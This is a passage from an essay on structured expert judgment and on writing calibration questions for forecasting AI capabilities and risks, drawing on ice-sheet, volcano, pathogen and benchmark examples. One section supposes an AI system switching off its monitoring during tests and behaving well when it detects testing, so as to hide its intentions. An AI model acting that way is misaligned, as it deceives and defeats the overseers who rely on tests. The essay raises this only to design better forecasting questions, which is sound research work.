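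Opinion is similarly divided over marine ice cliff instability, a proposed mechanism in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating shelves in front of them are gone, exposing more cliffs behind. Bamber and colleagues compared their panel's estimates for Antarctica in 2100 with another team's simulations. The estimates were higher than the simulations without the mechanism and much lower than those with it. If either set of simulations is right, the panel's central estimate is a poor forecast, though its wide range may still fairly reflect the uncertainty. Lipscomb (2025) argues that the evidence for an influential projection of rapid Antarctic retreat was not strong enough for coastal planners to act on.

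The calibration questions also did not reveal that four of the 22 experts had misunderstood the target question. The researchers wanted to know how much the discharge would raise sea level, but these four estimated all the ice flowing past the point where it begins to float. That figure is too high where ice rests below sea level, because part of the ice only replaces water it was already displacing. One of the four had a high statistical accuracy score and a large weight. The researchers noticed the problem during the second workshop and used an ice sheet model to correct that expert's answers. A calibration question about the discharge of one well-measured glacier, worded exactly like the target question, might have exposed the confusion earlier.

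Some of the evidence in favor of the study does not depend on the calibration questions. The American and European panels met separately and produced similar estimates. With 5 degrees of warming, the best-scoring American combination had a median of 48 cm for 2100, and the European one 42 cm. This suggests the result does not depend much on who attended, though experts who read the same papers could share the same mistakes.

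### Eruptions and repeated panels

Volcanologists can check their forecasts sooner than glaciologists, who have to wait until 2100. The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, and its activity rose and fell for years. Aspinall and his colleagues used the classical model there in more than 70 rounds over 14 years. According to Bamber and colleagues, the panels assessed the same quantities each time as conditions changed, with some turnover among the experts.

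When experts are asked about the same volcano repeatedly, target questions from earlier rounds can become calibration questions. In the first round, the analyst has to take calibration questions from other eruptions or from the volcano's past. By the second round, the answers to some of the target questions are known. For example, if experts said in spring how likely a large collapse of the lava dome was before autumn, the analyst knows in autumn whether it happened and can use the question to test the same experts. Such questions are about as close to the target as calibration questions can be.

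Bamber and colleagues report that the Montserrat panels showed good consistency in their performance. Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy. The first ice sheet study's results in 2010 and 2012 had a correlation of 0.99, but that does not show whether they are accurate about sea level in 2100. On Montserrat, researchers can also compare the forecasts with the eruption. In 2016, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke described a public collection of classical model studies, the main resource for testing the method. But it left out the Montserrat data, the most useful series for this purpose.

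This gap is notable because much of the experience with the classical model comes from studies of volcanoes. Cooke and Goossens had collected roughly 67,000 individual judgments by 2008, and about 29,000 of them were about volcanoes and dams. About 3,000 came from health panels, including one on the new disease SARS.

Repeating a panel helps only when something happens between rounds. Vesuvius last erupted in 1944, so a panel on its next eruption could meet every year and learn only that it still had not erupted, as nearly every expert would have predicted.

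### New pathogens and an invading fish

Much of what determines how a new disease spreads is already familiar. *SEJ applications* (2022), a bibliography of studies that used structured expert judgment, lists several by Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues on COVID-19 in English primary schools. These studies covered contact patterns, ways to reduce risk, and infection rates among pupils returning to school in 2020. The number of people a child meets in a school day does not depend on the virus, so an analyst could write calibration questions about class sizes, attendance or contacts in an ordinary week. The best people to answer them might be teachers, even if they know no virology.

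This approach narrows the target questions to leave out the unprecedented part. A model of an outbreak still needs an estimate of how likely the virus is to pass from one child to another during a contact, which has to come from laboratory work, early cases or related viruses. Good scores on questions about school contacts are no evidence of skill at making that estimate.

For other diseases, the uncertainty about biology can't be set aside. *SEJ applications* lists a series of Canadian studies on prion diseases, the group that includes mad cow disease and its human form, variant CJD. The researchers asked experts about the same uncertainties twice. Prions can take years or decades to cause symptoms, so even a repeated panel has to wait a long time for evidence of how many people are infected. Cattle and sheep provide answers sooner, but as with toxicity, these help only to the extent that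 the disease behaves similarly in animals and people.

Another Canadian study on the list assessed the risk from XMRV, a virus related to one found in mice. Some researchers suspected that it caused chronic fatigue syndrome and spread through donated blood, but later work traced the apparent infections to laboratory contamination. Experts could have answered every calibration question about known blood-borne viruses correctly and still have been estimating the spread of an infection that people did not have.

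The same bibliography lists work by Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues on bighead and silver carp, two species of Asian carp that had not become established in Lake Erie. Both already live in large numbers in the Mississippi basin, where biologists can measure their growth, diet and effect on other species, and researchers have measured Lake Erie's present fish for decades. An analyst can therefore ask about the carp and the lake's present fish separately, as in the oyster study that Hanea and Nane describe. But a lake may offer the carp less food or fewer places to spawn than a river, so findings from the Mississippi may not apply to Lake Erie.

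The title of the group's 2014 paper includes the phrase "out-of-sample validation", but there was no real invasion to compare the experts' forecasts with. Bamber and colleagues explain that when the method is applied to a target that can't be observed, out-of-sample validation means cross-validation on the calibration questions. This cannot show whether an expert's skill on those questions carries over to forecasts about carp in Lake Erie.

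### What would play this part for AI

The table compares the cases. Its third column lists the measurable quantities closest to the target, which are not always the ones the analysts asked about.

| Case | Target | Nearest measurable quantities | Later evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets | Sea-level rise up to 2100 in the first study and 2300 in the second | Recent snowfall, melting and ice flow | None before 2050, the earliest target date |
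| Montserrat | Hazards from a continuing eruption | The same volcano's activity so far | Events between rounds |
| COVID-19 in schools | Contacts, infections and ways to reduce risk | Contacts in an ordinary school week | Contacts and infections after pupils returned |
| Asian carp | Effects on Lake Erie if the fish become established | The same fish in rivers and other fish in the lake | None unless the fish become established |

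In each case, the analysts could rely on a link between the measurements and the target that nearly everyone in the field accepts. Experts may be wrong about the size of an effect, but they agree on which quantities matter. Glaciologists, for example, disagree about how fast ice will flow but agree on how to calculate sea level from discharge, runoff and accumulation. Analysts studying carp could likewise rely on the fact that the fish have to eat in lakes as well as in rivers.

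AI-enabled cyberattacks have a link of this kind, because the total damage is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss per successful attack. Experts disagree about how much AI will change each factor, as glaciologists do about discharge, but someone who predicts the number of attacks well has shown a skill needed to predict the total damage.

There is no agreed way to calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system from test results. Suppose an analyst asks experts to predict the share of test runs in which a new system will try to switch off its monitoring. Some experts think this share reflects a tendency that would also appear outside the test, so a falling share means a falling risk. Others think a sufficiently capable system would recognize the test and behave well until it had a real chance of succeeding, so a falling share could mean that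 systems have become better at hiding what they would do. Experts from both groups could study previous results and predict the next one accurately, so their scores would measure their skill at forecasting test results without showing which group is right about the danger.

Before choosing the questions, an analyst could ask experts from each group which measurements would bear on the target if that group's theory were correct. This would be better than collecting whatever results are available. The most useful questions are those on which the theories make different predictions. In this example, they might concern how much a system's behavior changes when researchers give it stronger evidence that nobody is watching. This is like asking glaciologists about glaciers that have lost their floating ice, instead of about a year of snow and melting in Iceland.

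The second ice sheet study also suggests a simple check, calculating the target estimates with several cut-offs. If two groups of experts score nearly the same on the calibration questions but give very different worst-case estimates, the questions can't show which estimate to prefer, and the report should give both. Bamber and colleagues' choice of eight experts over two is a reasonable precedent for keeping more people when the scores are this close.

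There may be targets for which no set of questions is acceptable to both groups. The classical model aims for what Cooke and Goossens call rational consensus, in which everyone agrees on a method for combining the answers before seeing its result. They write that this goal is not feasible if relevant calibration questions can't be found, and that the analyst should then choose another goal. One alternative is a census, which describes the range of opinion in a field without claiming to identify the better judges. For loss of control, a census would report how many experts hold each theory and what probabilities each group gives, and readers would choose between the theories themselves.

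## Writing questions from resolved facts about benchmarks, compute and deployment

Many facts about AI have been published, but few are ready to use as calibration questions. To ask how good AI systems were at hacking by the end of 2025, for example, an analyst has to choose a benchmark, a cut-off date, a rule for which results count and a record of the scores. Any of these choices can decide whether the true answer falls inside an expert's 90 percent range.

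*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey about AI progress in 2025. AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks, the risk levels OpenAI would give its systems in four categories, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology.

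Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, later helped compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Most respondents heard about the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter, so they were not a selected panel. About 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

### Seven forecasts and their outcomes

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python software for AI systems to fix. Cybench is the set of 40 hacking puzzles that SaferAI also used. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The revenue question covered OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. Public concern is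 the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology when the pollster Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80 percent ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, score | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified, percent | 55 | 88 | 80.9 | 87.0 percent |
| Cybench, percent | 35 | 62 | 82 | 70.0 percent |
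| OSWorld, percent | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 85.8 percent |
| FrontierMath, percent | 2 | 40 | 40.7 | 76.5 percent |
| Annualized revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 57.7 percent |
| Public concern, percent | about 0.4 | 2 | 0.625 | 73.0 percent |

On average across the seven questions, 77 percent of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the expected 80 percent, but for revenue only 58 percent did. These figures cover only the minority of respondents who gave valid ranges, 111 to 149 people per question.

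The next table gives the percentiles of an invented expert who expects slightly slower change than the median respondent.

| Question | 5th | 50th | 95th | Outcome | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.13 | 50th to 95th |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 86 | 94 | 80.9 | 5th to 50th |
| Cybench | 42 | 58 | 78 | 82 | Above 95th |
| OSWorld | 35 | 55 | 70 | 72.6 | Above 95th |
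| FrontierMath | 20 | 38 | 65 | 40.7 | 50th to 95th |
| Annualized revenue | 9 | 15 | 26 | 30.4 | Above 95th |
| Public concern | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.625 | 5th to 50th |

The counts are 0, 2, 2 and 3, from the lowest bin to the highest. The formula gives T = 9.26 and a statistical accuracy score of about 0.026, so this expert would get little weight next to a colleague with a score of 0.5.

But much of the low score comes from the questions. Epoch AI first published 66.3 percent as the outcome for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6. The earlier figure is below this expert's 95th percentile, and using it would raise the score to 0.18. The starting value for revenue was also out of date. If the expert had reached estimates of $9, $15 and $26 billion by multiplying $4.7 billion, the same multiples of a more accurate $6.4 billion would have been about $12, $20 and $35 billion, and the outcome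 would have fallen in the third bin. Both changes together would raise the score twentyfold, to 0.53, with no change in the expert's judgment.

### What went wrong with the questions

The $4.7 billion total combined figures from different dates. OpenAI's $3.6 billion was from August 2024, and its revenue had grown by half by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome of $30.4 billion. The old figure explains part of the error, but respondents also failed to foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold.

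The starting value for Cybench was also too low. Respondents read that the best system had solved 35 percent of the tasks, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues did not know this at the time.

On FrontierMath, the starting value changed while the survey was open. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 24 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. The overall median forecast of 40 percent was almost exactly right, but it combined forecasts made before and after the announcement. The median before it was far too low, below even o3's score, and the median after it was somewhat too high. Analysts should date every starting value and make sure that all experts answer with the same information.

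Some respondents may also have misread the revenue question. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company the December figure is much higher than the revenue for the whole year. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion. She had thought the question was about the whole year, and the three companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to that. But she concluded the misreading had made no difference, because she must have multiplied the starting value she was given. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant yearly revenue, and the other 22 could have meant either. An analyst can prevent this confusion by spelling out the calculation in the question and giving both figures for the previous year.

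Outcomes can change after publication because benchmarks change. OSworld's maintainers update it continuously. They changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks use live web data. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known errors in only 2 percent of FrontierMath's problems and assumed 10 percent to be cautious. After a later review, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that scores rose but the ranking of systems stayed much the same. The current data may therefore no longer show the 40.7 percent. The question should name the version of the benchmark, and the analyst should keep a dated copy of the source. Our World in Data, for example, has archived Epoch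 AI's benchmark data as it stood on January 30, 2026.

Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would rate any system as a high risk for persuasion by the end of 2025, but in April OpenAI replaced its rating scheme and stopped tracking persuasion. The new scheme also redefined the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May the organizers expected to resolve the question about that category as ambiguous, which would have made its forecasts impossible to score, but they finally resolved it as yes. When questions are about the future, organizers should decide in advance how to resolve them if a category disappears or changes its meaning. When questions are about facts that are already settled, organizers can leave out any with this problem.

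The best score on a benchmark also depends on which systems people test and which results they publish. The RE-Bench outcome came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The Cybench outcome of 82 percent is 32 out of 39 tasks, because Anthropic had only 39 of the 40 running. On FrontierMath, the 24 percent for o3 was OpenAI's own result, but the final 40.7 percent came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was only about 18.7 percent. Many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so their Cybench forecasts were partly about what companies would publish. A question that names one system and one evaluator avoids most of these problems.

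When scores cannot exceed 100 percent, optimists and pessimists do not run the same risks, because an expert whose 95th percentile is 98 can hardly be surprised on the high side. The practical maximum can also be well below 100. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, often tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark. Yet systems sometimes passed faulty tests because they had seen the solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The median forecast of 88 percent may still have been too high because of flaws in the benchmark, not because respondents overestimated AI. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*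 reports that *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, also put the score too high, at 85 percent by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5.

A percentage question works best when the likely answers are in the middle of the scale. The analyst should limit the background range for the information score to 0–100, since extending it by the usual tenth at each end can include impossible values.

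A question that avoids most of these faults might read:

> What was the highest percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that any AI system had solved by December 31, 2025, with one attempt per task? A result counts if a developer or outside evaluator had published it by that date and it covers at least 475 of the 500 tasks. Later corrections don't count. At the end of 2024, the best such result was 62 percent.

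The answer is 80.9 percent. The one-attempt rule matters because OpenAI's 71.7 percent for o3 was the best of five attempts, and Binksmith and colleagues did not count it. The minimum number of tasks allows for evaluators who leave out tasks that fail to run on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 477 tasks for GPT-5, 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 484 for its own tests. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and the real effect is probably much smaller.

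### Benchmark results

The most convenient source is Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, which anyone can download. It combines results from Epoch AI's own tests, including their settings and standard errors, with results from official leaderboards and developers.

A published score is an exact record of what somebody reported, but a much less exact measure of what a system can do. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, give or take 3 points. It attributes the gap to different test settings but could not say which ones. Scores can also change with the software that connects a model to its tools. When Epoch AI upgraded this software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly.

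Newer benchmarks are not necessarily more reliable. After finding the faults in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are faulty.

Indexes that combine many benchmarks don't depend on any single one, but they have no natural unit and their makers can rescale them. The Manifold question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* lets its resolver adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous if what the scores mean changes. That discretion may be acceptable in a prediction market, but experts whose weights depend on the answer could reasonably object.

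| Model question | Unit | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests on the original version of FrontierMath by December 31, 2025? | Percent of problems | 40.7 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. What average did Epoch AI measure over 16 runs? | Percent of questions | 55 | Epoch AI |

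The GPQA question is older than the other, but unlike forecasts of best scores, it tests how much an expert trusts developers' own figures.

### Compute, chips and energy

Facts about hardware range from meter readings to estimates from satellite photographs. Irish electricity statistics are among the most precise. The Central Statistics Office (2026) publishes the metered consumption of Ireland's data centers for each quarter. The four quarters of 2025 add up to 7,662 gigawatt-hours, and the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026) gives a yearly total of 7,663, so rounding is the only visible error. However, the figures cover all data centers, including many that have little to do with AI.

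Data centers' electricity demand grew 17 percent worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. For data centers that focus on AI, the agency's figure is 50 percent, as Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. A question about either figure has to say which data centers it covers and that the answer is the agency's estimate.

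Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publishes its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses these reports and estimated prices to work out how many chips the company has sold. Nvidia's chief executive has said that, up to October 2025, the company sold 4 million Hopper chips and the equivalent of 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors are modest, but the model is not fully independent of Nvidia's statement. When Epoch AI fixed a programming mistake that had lowered its Hopper estimate, the new total was higher than Nvidia's figure, and Epoch AI raised its price assumptions so that the total hardly changed. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

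Questions about chips need to define their units and time periods. Nvidia's chief executive spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting each package as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon. Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended on January 26, 2025, so an expert who assumes it matches the calendar year will be off by almost a year.

Estimates for individual data centers are less precise. Epoch AI estimates the power of computing equipment from building permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and calculates that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth in 80 percent of cases. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. These figures are for a building's total power, which is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment alone,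 so question writers have to specify which they mean.

A comparison of two sites is subject to the errors in both estimates. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the power estimates for both sites have independent errors of the usual size, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent, even without counting uncertainty about the chips. An expert's median of 9 percent could therefore be too high or too low. Totals have a further problem, because Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks cover about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

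An analyst can make the answer exact by asking what figure Epoch AI published, but experts are then partly forecasting Epoch AI's methods, and those who know the methods have an advantage. Such estimates are better kept for questions where experts' ranges are likely to be much wider than the estimate's error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a headline figure of "more than 15 million" H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Headline figures like this are also unsuitable as they stand, because a lower limit does not show which bin the true value is in. The analyst has to find the underlying estimate.

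| Model question | Unit | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much metered electricity did data centers in Ireland use from October to December 2025? (A year earlier: 1,830) | Gigawatt-hours | 1,991 | Central Statistics Office, published July 7, 2026 |
| What was Nvidia's data center revenue from computing products, without networking, in the first three quarters of its fiscal year 2026, roughly February to October 2025? (Previous full fiscal year: 102.3) | $ billion | 111.0 | Nvidia's quarterly reports, collected by Epoch AI |
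| How many Blackwell GPUs had Nvidia sold outside China by October 2025, counting each two-part package as one? | Million | 3 | Nvidia's statement, quoted by Epoch AI |

### Revenue, use and harm

Facts about deployment are closer to most risk targets than facts about chips, but the records are worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private companies in 2025, so the revenue outcome depended on what they chose to announce and on press reports. xAI also acquired the social network X after the survey had closed, so Binksmith and colleagues had to plan to estimate how much of the combined revenue came from AI. Listed companies are a safer choice because they publish audited accounts, although few report AI revenue separately.

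User numbers are usually companies' own claims. OpenAI has reported weekly users of ChatGPT and Google has reported monthly users of its Gemini app, and these figures cannot be compared without knowing how often people come back. A usable question names the company, the product and the period.

Preprints also provide a measure of AI adoption. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures measure what authors disclose, so a new custom or rule about acknowledgments could raise them even if nobody used AI more.

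The CVE Program gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed software vulnerability, and anyone can count the records by date in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. These counts are precise if the analyst specifies the day of the search, since the program sometimes withdraws records. But they measure how many flaws people find and report, so they may rise even as damage falls if AI helps defenders find flaws before criminals do.

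Records of harm are the least reliable. The AI Incident Database collects cases largely from news reports, so its counts depend on what journalists cover, and contributors may add a case long after it happened. An analyst can reduce the effect of late additions by asking about a period that ended at least a year ago. The dependence on news coverage remains, so the database is better suited to questions about a particular kind of incident in one country than to worldwide totals.

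Opinion polls measure public reaction directly, but the share of people who give a particular answer may be tiny. The organizers' figure for public concern, 0.625 percent, is an average that depends on which months are included. Cotra gives 1 percent for December 2025 alone. An expert's median estimate of 0.8 percent would be too high by the first figure and too low by the second.

| Model question | Unit | Answer | Source |
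|---|---|---|---|
| What was the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (without X) in December 2025, multiplied by twelve? (December 2024: about 6.4) | $ billion | 30.4 | AI Digest's resolution, in Epoch AI |
| What share of mathematics preprints posted on arXiv in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI? (April 2026: 4) | Percent | 25 | Epoch AI, September 18, 2026 |
| How many vulnerability records did the National Vulnerability Database publish from July to September 2026, without those later rejected? | Records | The count on a date the analyst sets | National Vulnerability Database |

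The answers in all these tables are public, so the analyst also has to prevent experts from looking them up.

### What these facts test

On the five benchmarks, the median respondent was nearly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. The forecasts of wider effects were worse. Revenue was almost double its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast.

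Respondents gave a 60 percent probability that OpenAI's risk rating for cybersecurity would rise and 65 percent that its rating for AI systems acting autonomously would. They gave only 30 percent to a rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Many respondents argued that AI would not invent truly new threats. They may have been right, but a system could also receive the higher rating by giving enough help to someone with basic training. So some of them misjudged the step from what a system knows to what a person can do with it. A company's rating is a judgment and not a measured harm, so even this question covers only part of that step.

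Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on questions about real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. People do better on benchmark questions if they know the recent trend and the test's quirks, such as faulty tasks. This knowledge helps forecast the pace of AI progress, but it is little help in predicting how quickly businesses will buy AI products or how much attackers will gain from them.

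Accuracy on the benchmark questions also did not separate people with different longer-term views. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced a new edition of the survey, remarks that the respondents' success on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to reach human-level machine intelligence by 2030, their median date. But respondents who expected it after 2030 did only slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

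Scoring experts only on benchmark questions can therefore give a high weight to someone with poor judgment about effects. Suppose an expert's ranges contain the outcomes of all five benchmark questions, with two outcomes below the median and three above it. The expert's statistical accuracy score is 0.74. If the analyst adds three questions about revenue, adoption and recorded harm, and the outcomes are all above the expert's 95th percentile, the score drops to 0.034.

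For a target such as the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, one or two benchmark questions are enough to cover the pace of capability gains. Most of the others should be about what people did with the systems, even though those answers take longer to find and are less exact. Some questions could pair a capability measure with a real-world outcome. For example, experts could be given the Cybench scores for two years and asked how much the number of publicly named ransomware victims changed between those years.

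## Preventing looked-up answers and insider knowledge

A calibration question tests an expert's judgment only if the expert doesn't know the answer. Experts may know it because they remember a published figure or look one up, or because they saw the result at work before publication. AI panels face both problems. Anyone can find the 80.9 percent score for SWE-bench Verified with a single search or chatbot question, and nobody monitors experts who answer from home. Many of the best-informed specialists work for the companies whose results the questions cover.

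### What lookup does to the score

Suppose an expert looks up the answers to ten questions and gives a narrow range around each one, so that no true value falls in the outer bins. If the true values split evenly between the two inner bins, T = 20 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) = 2.11, and the statistical accuracy score is about 0.55. An honest expert can get at most 0.83 on ten questions, so the penalty for looking up the answers is small.

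A high information score more than makes up for the lower statistical accuracy score. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who knows that the answer is 80.9 might give percentiles of 80, 81 and 82, which have an information score of about 3.2. Expert A in the earlier example had the best possible statistical accuracy score and an information score of 0.39. On a panel of these two, the expert who looked everything up would get 85 percent of the weight and A would get 15 percent. A cut-off between 0.55 and 0.83 would exclude the expert who looked everything up, but the cut-off with the highest product of scores would probably keep the narrow ranges. The combined answer would also easily beat equal weights on the calibration questions, so the usual check on the weights would seem to confirm them.

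The test penalizes experts whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth too often, since one true value in ten should fall outside them. But on a short set of questions, an honest expert may well have no misses.

| Number of questions | Score of an expert who looked up every answer | Chance that a well-calibrated expert has no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
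| 40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. An expert who looked up every answer would score above 0.05 on any set of fewer than about 38 questions, which is more than twice as many as the second ice sheet panel answered.

Looking up only some of the answers is even harder to detect. Expert B, who underestimated the pace of progress, had counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a score of 0.006. If B had looked up the four answers in the last bin, the counts could have been 1, 4, 5 and 0, which would have scored 0.68, higher than for someone who looked up all ten. An expert who knows both the answers and the scoring rule can score higher still by placing one true value in each outer bin. Asking more questions therefore catches only the most careless cheating.

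### How often people look answers up

Most of the evidence on looking up answers comes from online surveys of political knowledge. Clifford and Jerit (2016) describe a lively debate about how common the practice is. YouGov's *The Myth of Cheating on Self-Completed Surveys* (2012) reports that researchers checked the browser histories of 505 respondents and found only two who had searched for answers.

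Later studies found that many more respondents looked up answers. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, matched survey answers to the browsing records of a German panel. They found that 23 percent of respondents looked up at least one answer over four rounds of questions. The rate for single questions ranged from 0 to 12 percent and was highest for those that asked people to type in a name. These figures may be too low, because the researchers could not see searches on unregistered devices.

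In *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, DeBell used questions so obscure that people who answered correctly had almost certainly looked up the answer. One asked for the year of a little-known Supreme Court decision. In four studies, 17 to 29 percent of people given no instructions answered the first of these questions correctly. DeBell also cites student samples in which 24 to 41 percent admitted looking answers up, and suggests that students may be more eager to appear knowledgeable.

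Experts may share that motive. Style and Jerit (2020) found that people who look up answers also exaggerate their political engagement, for example by falsely claiming to have voted. In the German panel, lookup was more common among educated people and those confident in their political competence, but less common among those who knew more. AI specialists are likely to be educated, confident and knowledgeable, so these results don't show whether they would look up more answers or fewer. Searching is also a normal part of their work, and some may not realize that it spoils the exercise.

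Chatbots have made it easier to look up answers since most of these studies were done. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in 2025 on two websites that pay for small tasks. The share who seemed to have used a chatbot to write an answer was below 10 percent on Prolific and above 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study measured help with writing, not searches for facts, and the difference between the websites is too large to support a guess about experts. Its best evidence of chatbot use was copying and pasting, which would do little to detect lookup on a calibration question, because anyone can read three numbers off one screen and type them into another.

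### What laboratory staff know first

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the decision to publish took some thought because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from the results of 13 models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

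Suppose an analyst had asked a panel in early November how many times faster the loss was falling than before 2026. An outsider who expected the old trend to continue would have given a median near 1 and probably a 95th percentile far below 7. An OpenAI employee who had seen the measurements could have given a narrow range around the answer. Insiders would have had the same advantage with a figure from September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. Some staff would have known roughly how much work the agents were doing long before the announcement.

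Insiders can gain a lot from a few such questions. If expert B had known the four surprising answers from work instead of looking them up, the effect on the score would have been the same.

Some employees can also influence an outcome. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and then announced that it had succeeded. The company both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, so an employee involved in that decision would not have been forecasting in the ordinary sense. A company can also change the best benchmark score of the year by releasing a model in January instead of December, or by not publishing a result. Probably no one would delay a product to improve their score on an expert panel, but an employee who knows the release schedule can already answer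 the question.

One argument for rewarding insider knowledge is that the panel's purpose is to estimate what AI will do, and employees who have seen the newest systems know relevant things. Outsiders who had not heard about the faster fall in pretraining loss had outdated information, which probably made their forecasts of next year's capabilities worse. If the analyst removes every question on which insiders have an advantage, the weights will understate how much more insiders know.

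On the other hand, the score is supposed to measure how well experts judge what they are uncertain about. An employee who copies a number from an internal chart has not shown this ability, and may be badly overconfident about everything the chart leaves out. The advantage may not extend to the target either. Someone who knows OpenAI's pretraining loss has no special knowledge of other companies' models, or of how ransomware gangs will use them.

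Scoring on a question should exclude experts who already know the answer, but not those who only know something that helps them estimate it. An employee who has seen the loss up to June and predicts the December figure is using expertise, and the question tests whether they can judge how far the trend will continue. An employee who has already seen the December figure should not receive a score for that question. Their knowledge can still improve the panel's result through their answers to the target questions, and through the discussion if they are free to share it.

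Even with this rule, the choice of questions can favor one company's employees. If half the questions are about OpenAI's systems, its staff will have relevant internal knowledge more often than people at Google or a university. Analysts can reduce this advantage by spreading the questions across companies and using results from outside evaluators.

### Answers that AI models have memorized

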